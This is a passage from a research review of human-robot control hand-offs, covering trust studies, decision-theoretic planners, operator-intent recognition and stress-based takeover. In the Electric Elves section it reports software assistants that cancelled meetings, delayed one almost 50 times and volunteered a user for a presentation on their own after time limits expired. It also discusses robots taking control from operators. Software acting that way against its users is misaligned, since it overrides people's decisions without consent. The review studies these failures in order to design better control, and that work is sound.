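Under human-initiative control, people with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less (correlation −0.67). The researchers suggest that such people feel solely responsible for the outcome and are reluctant to delegate. This correlation comes from ten participants, so its plausible range is wide, from roughly −0.91 to −0.07. All 20 participants scored between 96 and 127 for locus of control, so the study can't show how people with a strongly external locus would react.

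Practice had a clearer effect on performance. Between the first and fifth runs, the average completion time fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds under human-initiative control and from 291.5 to 281.6 seconds under mixed-initiative control. An experienced operator took 273 and 272 seconds, respectively. After about an hour and a quarter, the participants were still significantly slower than the operator, so they probably had more to learn.

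Under mixed-initiative control, the average number of level changes by either side also fell, from 6 to 3.7 per run. The researchers took this as a sign that people learned to rely on the switcher. The drop was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction and makes significance easier to reach.

Neither paper tests sudden or unexplained hand-offs. The alarm, voice and screen notice accompanied every change, and training had taught participants the basics of how the switcher worked. They also knew that the noise and the comparison task would come, though not exactly when. The results suggest that trained people in predictable surroundings can come to trust software that occasionally takes control. A rescue worker with a few minutes' instruction would be much less prepared for it.

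### Imposed hand-offs and missing reasons

The evidence against imposing hand-offs on people is stronger than the evidence against leaving them unexplained. Vogl and colleagues varied these two factors separately in an experiment with 24 US Army aviators, reported in November 2025. The aviators did four tasks at once on a screen: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel tanks, responding to warning lights and following radio instructions. Software estimated their workload from the tasks they were doing and could take over any of the four.

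In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest that the participant hand a task to the software or take one back, and the participant decided. In the forced condition, the software made the change and the participant could not reverse it. Each participant completed a ten-minute session with each type of hand-off, both with and without an extra panel about the software's decisions. The simulation occasionally froze, and the participant answered questions about the situation. These answers were scored from 0 to 1.

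| Measure, averaged over both displays | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Comprehension | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Projection | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Score for radio instructions | 44 | 69 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the fuel task while it was automated | 26% | 13% |

Comprehension was much better with voluntary hand-offs, and the difference was highly significant. But Vogl and colleagues give only one example of a comprehension question, which was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round. People who have just pressed a switch themselves should find that easy to remember. The result is good evidence that people keep better track of who is doing what when they make the change themselves. It is weaker evidence that they understand the rest of the situation better, especially since perception was significantly worse with voluntary hand-offs and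 projection was about the same.

Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra attention to the automated fuel task as a sign of lower trust after forced hand-offs. The attention could also be sensible preparation, because the software might return the task at any moment without asking. Scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two types of hand-off.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suddenness either, because a voluntary hand-off gave participants notice, time to prepare and the right to refuse, and any of these could have helped. Comparing an immediate forced hand-off with one that follows a five-second countdown would show how much of the benefit comes from the warning alone.

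Asking for consent also has drawbacks, because each suggestion gives a busy person another decision to make. Vogl and colleagues found no significant overall difference in workload between the two types of hand-off. They also cite Casner and Schooler's (2014) argument that forced hand-offs can be a vital safety net when a person is incapacitated or responds too late. If the search robot's operator has collapsed, waiting for their agreement would defeat the purpose of the switcher.

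The evidence on unexplained changes is harder to interpret. The extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. Participants could work out from it why a change had happened, but it didn't give a reason for each one. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, but their published averages support this only in part. Comprehension was lower with the panel (0.70 versus 0.78), but projection was higher (0.63 versus 0.29). The averages for multitasking efficiency also favour the panel, although Vogl and colleagues report the opposite in the text. Until someone resolves these contradictions, it's unclear from the experiment whether the extra information helped or hurt.

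An older experiment, reported in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009), did include spoken reasons. Ten students worked with a simulated robot that they believed was real. They measured rocks while directing the robot by voice to a place where it could transmit their data. In one condition, the robot only followed commands. In the other, it could start looking for a transmission point or begin transmitting when time was short, even if that meant refusing a command. It announced that it was changing its goal, and when it refused a command, it explained what it was trying to do.

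Nine of the ten students gave the more independent robot a command that it refused, but they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed, at 4.6 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 9. It also completed an average of 2.6 transmissions in three runs, compared with 0.8 for the other robot. The students may have accepted its refusals because it gave reasons, or because it transmitted the data in time. Schermerhorn and Scheutz had no condition in which an equally capable robot refused commands without giving a reason, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

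## How can a robot decide when to hand over control, wait or act?

A robot that asks before a hand-off gives its operator notice and a chance to refuse, but it also needs a plan in case no answer comes. Suppose the search robot reaches a gap under a fallen beam, and its software can't tell whether the robot will fit. The operator could probably judge the gap better from the camera, but may be on the radio or may not notice the request, and the robot makes no progress while it waits. The robot can leave the decision to the operator, decide alone at once, or ask first and decide alone if no answer comes.

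Researchers treat this as a decision under uncertainty. They estimate how good and how likely each possible outcome is, then look for the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best result on average.

### Lessons from an office assistant

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a theory of when to hand over control, wait or act after their own software had made such decisions badly. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member a software assistant named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. It often had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

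The first version learned from users' answers when to ask and when to act alone. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room while no reply came. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. This helped at first, but everyday use led to some dramatic failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
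- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time limit had expired.

The time limit was the same however serious a mistake would be, and the software never considered a less disruptive way to gain time. Scerri and colleagues replaced this limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that end as soon as whoever has control makes the decision. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the software agent decide, and D for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. In H(5)A, the software asks the person, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides alone. In HDA, it asks, buys time if there is no answer, and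 decides alone if there is still none.

They compare strategies with four quantities:

- EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t. It combines the probability of each outcome with its value, and it can differ between the person and the software.
- P(t) describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment.
- W(t) is the total cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t.
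- Each D step has a price and a value, which is how far it sets back the clock that determines the cost of waiting.

For a strategy that asks the person and acts alone at time T, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers every moment when the person might reply in time, and the second covers the case where they don't. In both, waiting reduces the value of the decision.

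### How long to wait for an answer

Some invented numbers show how the robot at the beam can use this formula to decide how long to wait. Suppose the operator's decision is worth 100 points and the software's is worth 60. Until the operator replies, the chance of a reply is 5% per second. Waiting loses 0.1t points per second, where t is the time since the request, because a rescue team needs the robot's report more urgently as time passes.

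Waiting another second brings a 5% chance of a decision that is 40 points better, an average gain of 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. After five seconds, waiting loses 0.5 points per second, so the robot should keep waiting. After 20 seconds, the loss reaches 2 points per second and cancels the gain, so the robot should stop waiting and decide alone.

The same calculation for a faster and a slower operator gives these results:

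| Chance of a reply per second | Average time to reply | Best time limit | Utility of acting at once | Utility of asking, then acting at the limit | Utility of waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 s | 40 s | 60 | 90.2 | 90 |
| 5% | 20 s | 20 s | 60 | 74.7 | 60 |
| 2% | 50 s | 8 s | 60 | 63.0 | −150 |

For the middle operator, waiting indefinitely is no better than not asking at all, but asking with a time limit beats both by almost 15 points. The slowest operator gets the shortest limit because each second of waiting for this operator gains only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. After eight seconds, each further second of delay loses more than that.

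A time limit makes sense here only because each further second of waiting loses more points than the last. If waiting lost a steady 1 point per second, the 2 points gained would always outweigh the loss, and the robot should wait for as long as it takes. At a steady 3 points per second, it shouldn't ask in the first place. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the losses don't accelerate, software that was right to give a person control has no reason to take it back later.

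The robot might also gain time by asking the rescue team to check another room first. Suppose this sets the penalty for waiting back by ten seconds. If the robot asks at 20 seconds, its time limit moves to 30 seconds and its expected utility rises by about 4.3 points. The request is worthwhile if it inconveniences the team by less than that. Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because a person who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

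These calculations also explain why the five-minute limit failed. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they would give a presentation. Scerri and colleagues calculated that for a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first had an expected utility of 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting alone. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both options had an expected utility of 14.6.

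They also searched for the best strategies in randomly generated problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually enough to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, the best strategy was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then act.

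### What a Markov decision process adds

A strategy such as H(20)A fixes its steps in advance, but the situation may change during those 20 seconds. The operator may finish a radio call, or the link may fail. A planner can account for such changes by using a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of the situation. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the states that may follow, and the rewards and penalties. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Solving the model produces a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every state.

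To find this policy, the planner calculates a value V for each state s:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward for action a, with penalties counted as negative, and the sum is the average value of the states s′ that could come next. An action with a negative immediate reward can therefore still be worth choosing if it leads to better states later.

At the beam, the state could be just the number of seconds since the request and whether the operator has replied. After 19 seconds, deciding alone is worth 60 points, not counting the points already lost to waiting. Waiting one more second and then deciding is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 60 − 1.9 = 60.1, so the robot should wait. After 21 seconds, the same calculation gives 59.9, so the robot should act, which agrees with the earlier 20-second limit. If the state also records whether the operator is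 on the radio, the policy can set one limit for a busy operator and another for a free one, and switch between them when the call ends.

Scerri and colleagues built an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting. The states included the user's location, so Friday could ask a user who was at their desk, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still not at the meeting. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The assistants made mistakes, such as asking a few minutes too early, but never repeated the four failures.

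This is encouraging evidence from months of real use, but it doesn't show that planning ahead prevented every failure of this kind. Scerri and colleagues say that Friday stopped making endless five-minute delays because a single longer delay had a higher expected utility. But they had also set an infinite penalty for delaying any meeting a fourth time, which would have ended the problem anyway.

As experiments raised the model's penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday at first asked the user in more states, and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, rescheduling was clearly the wrong choice, so Friday again had less need to ask. It needed the user most when the penalty was moderate. A designer therefore can't assume that higher stakes always call for more questions.

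### Allowing for the operator's attention

Asking someone for a decision about a meeting is simpler than asking them to drive a robot. An operator who answers a request may still need many seconds to take over, as studies of takeover time in cars show. *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier, 2009) includes this delay in a model called a mixed-initiative MDP.

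The 2010 version, in Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues' *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, adds the operator's level of attention to the state. Attention runs from 0 to a maximum n and can rise by only one level at a time. The operator can drive only at the highest level, but can return control to the robot at any time. While the robot drives, it can request more or less attention with each action. The model penalizes attention, so keeping the operator alert all the time is rarely the best policy.

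With this model, the planner has to plan for help before the robot needs it. Suppose the operator's attention must rise by three levels, and each request has an 80% chance of raising it by one. The robot then needs 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 steps on average before the operator can drive. If the rubble is two steps away, a robot that has just started asking will probably have to wait at the edge. A good policy would have the robot start asking earlier, perhaps while it is still crossing a clear corridor.

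The probabilities also account for operators who are too busy to respond or who refuse. If the operator doesn't follow the plan's recommendation, the robot can still continue, because the policy covers every state in the model. In the researchers' illustration, a robot had to take pictures at three places on a 7 by 7 grid where some cells were hard for it to cross alone. They also tried the method on a real robot with an operator, and report that it drove by itself in clear areas and asked for help in cluttered ones. They give no measurements of workload, delays or disagreements, so the trial shows that the method can run on a robot but not whether it makes hand-offs easier for people.

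*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) models the operator's mental state as a separate MDP. That state can change because of a request from the robot, work the operator takes on, or an outside event. For the search robot, this model could represent a radio call that makes the operator unavailable even though the robot has done nothing.

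### When the operator's ability is uncertain

An attentive operator may still be tired or unskilled, and software can't observe this directly. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats the operator's condition as a hidden part of the state. In this paper, "shared autonomy" means that the system chooses at each step whether the person or the software takes control. The planner assigns a probability to each condition the operator might be in, together called a belief, and updates it from the results of the operator's actions.

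In one example, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four places. The chance of a good photo is 90% with an alert operator, 30% with a tired one and 60% with the software. Suppose the planner currently estimates a 70% chance that the operator is alert. The operator's chance of taking a good photo is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%, which is higher than the software's 60%.

If the operator takes a bad photo, the probability that they were alert falls to:

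(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 25%

The operator's expected chance of success is now only 45%, even without allowing for further tiredness, so the software should take the next photo. The planner doesn't need cameras or other sensors to monitor the operator, but it can respond only after the operator has done something badly. Live sensing of attention might give an earlier warning.

Costen and colleagues compared their planner with simpler ones in 2,000 simulated missions. It used less fuel than a planner that assumed the operator would tire after a fixed number of tasks, although the averages differed by less than 5% when both planners used the correct fatigue rate. The advantage grew when the operator tired sooner than the planners predicted, because the simpler planner kept giving control to a tired operator.

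The second test used the computer game *Angry Birds*, in which the player fires birds from a catapult at pigs. One program simulated a skilled human player and another an unskilled one. The planner did nearly as well when it started with the wrong probability that the player was skilled as when it started with the right one, because the first few shots helped it correct its estimate.

No people took part in either test. The planner's starting assumptions could be wrong, but it always had an accurate description of each type of operator it might meet. For the game, these descriptions came from 150 recorded games for each program. A real operator might fit none of the types, for example by being excellent at steering but poor at reading maps, or by improving during the mission. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) covers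 the harder case of several robots that need help from the same person, whose attention and skill are again uncertain.

### Taking control without asking

In most of these models, the robot mainly has to decide when to ask for help. Under mixed-initiative control, it can also take over when the operator is doing badly. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, built a planner that decides, at each step of a search for disaster victims, whether the robot follows the operator's commands or takes control. The planner estimates how thoroughly the robot has searched the surrounding area and whether the operator is still searching there or moving on. If the operator spends too long in one place, the robot can take over and head for unexplored space.

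Jiang and Odom tested the planner with three simulated operators in a simulated area of about 60 by 60 metres that contained ten victims. The novice drove in random directions, the expert knew where all the victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of the other two half the time. Over 30 runs, robot takeovers significantly improved the search with the novice and the intermediate operator, but made no significant difference with the expert. The robot took over most often from the novice and rarely from the expert.

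The experiment shows that the planner could distinguish good driving from bad in this simulation, but an operator who drives at random is very easy to improve on. The experiment also leaves out the conflict for control that Chiou and colleagues reported. The planner earns 10 points when the robot finds a victim, and the published reward includes no penalty for overriding the operator. This reward does not discourage the planner from annoying an operator who is inspecting a hazard sign and will take control straight back. Jiang and Odom say they did not address trust and plan tests with people next.

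The right penalty for a robot taking control depends on the circumstances, so a single fixed value won't suit every takeover. Taking control may cause no trouble if the operator has put down the joystick, but it may start a conflict if the operator pressed the button to regain control five seconds earlier. The planner can treat these cases differently only if its state records who last took control and how the operator responded.

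### The 2026 framework

Shekhar and colleagues propose adding this kind of information to the planning state, as an "interaction context" alongside the state of the task. The context covers who has the initiative, how the other side can respond, and whether the work is going normally or recovering from a problem. It can change after each action, so the planner can consider how a hand-off now will affect the operator's engagement and authority later.

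In one example, a robot has to cross a snowy bridge. The person must steer it across by teleoperation, even if the software estimates that another choice would be more efficient. If the operator is becoming less engaged, the policy might delay the crossing, ask for confirmation or, where suitable, let the robot go ahead alone. The planner chooses among these responses by comparing their long-term results, whereas a conventional design might have a separate fixed rule for each.

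The framework could help with conflicts over control, although the abstract doesn't use them as an example. If the context records that the operator has just rejected a takeover, the planner could predict that another would probably fail too and use up the operator's attention, so asking for confirmation might have a higher value. Chiou and colleagues' switcher can't make this comparison, because it reacts to poor progress the same way whether the operator welcomed the last change or reversed it.

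Shekhar and colleagues say that their model reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. They avoid modelling what the person believes about the robot, what the person thinks the robot believes, and so on, because these nested beliefs quickly make planning very difficult. Leaving them out makes the framework simpler to use, but the designer still has to specify how people respond to requests and takeovers.

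Their published abstract leaves all proofs and experimental details to a longer paper. October's *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) is probably that paper, because it covers the same subject, acknowledges the same French funding project and cites much of the same work. The abstract claims that the framework produces richer policies than earlier models but gives no figures to support this. On its own, it proposes a way to plan hand-offs but doesn't show that people find them easier.

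### The planner's dependence on a model of the person

All these methods need numbers that describe the operator, and wrong numbers can make a sensible plan harmful. In the example at the beam, if the robot uses the 20-second limit that is best for the middle operator but is working with the slowest one, its expected utility is 57.8 points, less than the 60 it would get by never asking. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes in their settings hardly affected Friday's decisions near the values they used, but had large effects elsewhere.

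Reliable estimates of how an operator will reply are hard to get for rescue work, because the robot may meet its operator on the day of the disaster, whereas an office assistant can observe its user's replies for months. Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer from the user would be correct, but an operator who has had only a few seconds to look at the beam may well misjudge it.

Software can learn some of this during use. Rigter's *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) includes work with Lacerda and Hawes on a robot that learns when to switch control without a prior model of the person or the task. The robot tries to minimise a penalty that includes the operator's effort. Designers don't have to guess all the numbers beforehand, but the robot has to learn from experience, so some of its early hand-offs are likely to be poor.

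Even with a perfect model, the robot could surprise the operator. For example, an operator may have studied the gap for 19 seconds and be reaching for the joystick when the time limit expires and the robot drives off. To the operator, this is a sudden and unexplained takeover. The limit is still the best one on average, because the model treats silence as no reply and has no state for an operator who is about to reply.

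A planner that adapts to the operator may even be harder to predict than a simple rule. It might wait 40 seconds in the morning and eight seconds in the afternoon because its estimate of the operator's reply time has risen, and the operator would have no obvious way of knowing. In the beam example, a fixed limit of 15 seconds scores slightly lower than the best limit for each operator, by 3.5 points with the fastest, 0.5 with the middle one and 1.9 with the slowest. If operators act sooner or make better decisions because they know how long they have, that could easily make up the difference.

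People also adapt to the planner. Some Electric Elves users began to arrive at meetings a minute or two early, so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others asked for more control over what Friday could do, and Scerri and colleagues added a way to set firm rules. Users could forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, for example, or require it to ask them in certain situations. The planner then looked for the best policy that obeyed these rules.

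A search robot's operator could use the same method to forbid the software from driving the robot away while the joystick is in use. That rule would hold even if the planner's estimates of the operator were wrong. But no Electric Elves user was able or willing to supply ten rules, and even ten left Friday with a very large number of possible strategies.

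## Can the robot avoid conflicts by working out what the operator is doing?

A rule that protects an operator who is using the joystick does not protect one who has let go of it to read a hazard sign. A control switcher that only compares speeds can't distinguish this operator from one who has turned away to answer the radio.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to tell such cases apart in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022). Their hierarchical switcher extends the speed-based one Chiou and colleagues tested. The new switcher uses the operator's head pose to estimate whether the operator is attending to the robot, and the robot's heading and distance from known places to estimate where the operator wants to go.

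### Is the operator watching?

Petousakis and colleagues had already built a head-pose module for their own switcher. A webcam on the screen films the operator, and a neural network estimates how far the operator has turned their head left or right. A running average smooths the estimates, so a quick glance aside has little effect. The researchers ran a pilot experiment to find which head angles meant a person was attending to the screen. They chose head pose over eye tracking because it needs only an ordinary webcam and because a turn of the head is a more obvious signal than an eye movement.

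The direction someone faces is only a rough guide to their attention. An operator can stare at the camera picture while listening to the radio, or look down at a paper floor plan to decide where the robot should go next. Eye tracking would be more precise, but Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) point out in *Attune* that it can't show why a person's gaze has shifted. They built a tool with which operators explain their own gaze shifts afterwards. *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025) found that head direction reliably showed where people were attending but was not the best way to control a robot directly in critical tasks. With the switcher, an operator who turns away can trigger a hand-off without meaning to.

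### Where is the operator going?

In *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues estimate the operator's goal with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives. Their method starts with a list of places the operator may want to inspect, such as a leaking pipe or a victim's location. For each place, it measures the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the place, and the length of the path there around any obstacles. Path length is more informative than straight-line distance because a room just behind a wall may be a long drive away.

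At each update, the method calculates a new probability for every place:

new probability ∝ e^(−angle/0.6) × e^(−path/0.4) × predicted probability

It first scales both measurements to run from 0 to 1, and afterwards rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The path length term has the smaller divisor, so it falls faster, and a given difference in scaled path length has more effect than the same difference in scaled angle. The predicted probability is the previous one, adjusted for a 20% chance that the operator has changed their goal since the last update.

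Suppose the search robot's operator has been driving towards an office but now turns towards a stairwell. The software currently gives an 80% probability that the office is the operator's destination. For this example, an angle of 180 degrees and a path of 20 metres each count as 1 on their scales.

| Step | Office | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Previous probability | 80% | 20% |
| Predicted probability | 68% | 32% |
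| Angle from heading | 90° (0.5) | 18° (0.1) |
| Path length | 6 m (0.3) | 8 m (0.4) |
| Product of the two evidence terms | 0.205 | 0.311 |
| Evidence × predicted probability | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| New probability | 58% | 42% |

The office is still the more likely goal, because one update isn't enough to outweigh the earlier evidence. A second update with the same measurements raises the stairwell's probability to 55%. If the measurements never changed, it would level off at about 73%, because the method always allows for the operator switching goals. This keeps the probability of any one goal from getting so high that the software is slow to detect a switch.

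Operators can also tell the software where they are going by clicking on the map. In the published settings, the chosen place starts with a 95% probability of being the destination, which falls steadily to 35% over ten seconds as the click becomes less informative.

Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the method with four expert operators, who each drove a simulated robot five times through each of four layouts. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of each run's predictions that had the right place, and compared their method with two older ones.

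| Layout | New method | New method with clicks | Better of the two older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator changes goal midway | 85.3% | not tested | 89.1% |
| Goal behind obstacles | 94.0% | not tested | 54.0% |
| Three goals in sequence | 67.7% | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Two random goals out of five | 65.0% | 95.6% | 57.6% |

Including path length clearly helped when obstacles stood in the way. The method did worst when several places lay in roughly the same direction. In the third layout, for example, the robot started out facing the second place on the route, and the path to it was about as long as the path to the first, so the software tended to predict the wrong one. Clicks largely solved this problem, but a busy operator has to remember to make them.

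These results give little evidence of how well the method would work with other operators. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the 20 runs in each layout as independent, although the same four people produced all of them. The researchers also chose the method's settings by hand.

A more basic limitation is that the software has no option for "somewhere else", so it always divides the full 100% probability among the places on its list. If an operator stops at a hazard sign that isn't on the list, the software may assign a high probability to the centre of the room. Adding a category for unknown goals could lower that probability, though the designer would still have to decide what evidence should count towards the new category.

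### Ranking the rules

The hierarchical switcher combines these estimates in seven rules, ranked by how critical the situation is. If two rules recommend different actions, the higher-ranked rule takes priority. Petousakis and colleagues had used the same principle in their switcher, where the first rule that applied took priority. They ranked the operator's attention and the current level of autonomy above the robot's progress.

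A simplified four-step hierarchy shows how such a ranking works. Steps 1, 2 and 4 follow Petousakis and colleagues' design. Step 3 shows how an estimate of intent could be used and is not one of their seven published rules.

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is in teleoperation, switch to self-navigation.
2. If the operator is looking away and the robot is navigating by itself, keep self-navigation.
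3. If the operator is watching and seems to be driving to a different place from the software's goal, leave the operator in control.
4. In all other cases, compare the robot's speed with the planner's recommendation and switch if the shortfall is large.

Suppose the operator stops the robot in a corridor and turns to the radio. Step 1 applies, so the software drives the robot on towards the goal on the map. It doesn't need to wait until the robot has made poor progress for some time, because the operator's head pose already suggests that nobody is driving.

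Suppose the operator is watching the screen and steers the robot out of the corridor to explore a side room. A speed-based switcher would take over, but steps 1 and 2 of the hierarchy don't apply here. If the side room is on the list and the software has recognised it as the new goal, step 3 leaves the operator in control. The software doesn't use the speed comparison, so it doesn't start a conflict for control.

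If the operator has instead stopped at an unlisted hazard sign, the software may still estimate that they are heading for the original goal. Step 4 then applies, and the software takes over as the earlier switcher would. Intent recognition prevents this conflict only if the software can represent what the operator is doing.

The ranking also has a drawback when the robot gets stuck while its operator is looking away. Step 2 keeps the robot in self-navigation, which avoids giving a busy operator the kind of interruption that frustrated some of Petousakis and colleagues' participants. But the robot stays stuck until the operator looks back, so it also needs a way to signal for help.

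### Fewer conflicts, and fewer changes

The 2022 trial compared the hierarchical switcher with the earlier speed-based one in a simulated disaster-response and inspection task. Thirteen people took part. The averages in the table are per run.

| Measure | Earlier switcher | Hierarchical switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts, reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
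| Changes of level by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All changes of level | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Runs without a collision | 5 | 10 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

This is much more direct evidence about conflict than the 2021 experiments, because the researchers counted the conflicts. The experimenters' count fell by 52% and the participants' by 57%. The agreement is reassuring, but both counts depend on human judgement. Participants who found one switcher less annoying might have remembered fewer conflicts with it, and experimenters who knew which switcher was running might have expected fewer. Time-stamped records of quick reversals would provide an independent check.

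The number of software changes fell almost as much as the number of conflicts. By the experimenters' count, there were 0.85 conflicts per software change with the earlier switcher and 0.86 with the hierarchical one. Based on the participants' figures, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.69. The hierarchical switcher therefore seems to have reduced conflict mainly by intervening less often. When it did intervene, operators may have been about as likely to object as before.

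Intervening less often could still be an improvement if the switcher skipped changes that operators didn't need. But raising the threshold of a speed-based switcher would also make it intervene less. Comparing the hierarchical switcher with a less sensitive version of the earlier one, set to make about 5.5 changes per run, would show how much the estimates of attention and intent contribute. If those estimates are useful, the hierarchical switcher should still take over promptly when the operator looks away, while the less sensitive version would leave the robot idle for longer.

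Total collisions fell from 16 to three, and the three happened in separate runs. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* reports Z = −2.266 and p = 0.23 for this difference, but that Z corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.023, so the printed p-value is probably missing a zero. If so, the drop is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, which it would not be with the printed value.

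Completion times did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that fewer conflicts made people faster. It also had only 13 participants and took place in a simulator. A real building would add delayed video, unmapped obstacles and unexpected things to inspect, which all make it harder to infer the operator's intent.

### Newer ways to infer intent

Some researchers have since added the operator's gaze to the evidence about intent. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that picks items out of a container. The software uses joystick movements and eye tracking to estimate which of six items the operator wants. In this form of shared control, the software takes a larger share of control as its uncertainty falls.

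They measure uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when all six items are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The software's weight is 1 minus the entropy. If one item has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, the entropy is about 0.27, and the software's weight is 0.73. But if two items have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is only 0.39, so the software gets a weight of 0.61 even though it has no basis for choosing between them. The software can therefore gain considerable influence by ruling out most of the wrong goals, before it has identified the right one.

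The 20 participants retrieved an item in 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two older methods. They also used the joystick at least 60% less. This could mean that they had less need to steer against the software, but it could also mean only that the arm did more on its own. Genua and colleagues did not count how often participants steered against the software. Their method also requires the possible goals to be known in advance.

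*A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) tests intent prediction on a task closer to the search robot's. Participants drove a real wheeled robot around foam obstacles, found and marked three of six candidate locations, and then drove to a final goal. They rated their workload, the usability of each method and the robot's assistance. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying operators' behaviour and intent in search and rescue.

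A robot may be able to infer a task without a list of places. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a model that predicts the operator's overall mission from video of a period of teleoperation. When control switches to the robot, its software receives this prediction as a verbal instruction. This could keep a robot from pursuing an outdated goal after a hand-off. However, the method determines only what the robot should do once it has control, not when the switch should happen.

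Asking the operator to confirm the goal avoids some of this guesswork. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people in a virtual-reality simulation looked at a target and confirmed it before the robot grasped and placed the object. They finished sooner and reported less workload than with a joystick, but placed objects more precisely with the joystick. Confirmation makes the robot less likely to act on a casual glance, but requires one more action from the operator.

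### Stress and workload as signals

Software could also decide when to take over by estimating whether the operator is struggling. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a two-armed robot in *Affective Shared Autonomy*. Their software estimates the operator's emotional state from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness stays above a threshold for one second, the software takes over one arm while the operator continues to control the other.

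Thirty people took part in three groups of ten. One group worked without assistance, one received assistance based on the geometry of the task, and one received assistance based on their estimated emotions. After each task, participants reviewed recordings and labelled how they had felt. Negative states made up 13.4% of the labels in the unassisted group, 9.0% in the geometry group and 11.0% in the emotion group. Assistance based on emotions was therefore not clearly better at preventing distress than assistance based on geometry, although the emotion group reported the most focused or happy states.

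The software correctly identified the operator's exact state only 25.9% of the time. Operators were focused for most of the task, so a program that always output "focused" would probably have scored higher. An estimate this unreliable is a weak basis for taking control from someone, even if the software first waits for a full second of consistent evidence.

Liang and colleagues report that participants who were concentrating on the camera picture missed the on-screen messages about assistance, which led to "minor control conflicts" when the software took over. The researchers did not count these conflicts, so their results don't show whether estimating emotions made them more or less common.

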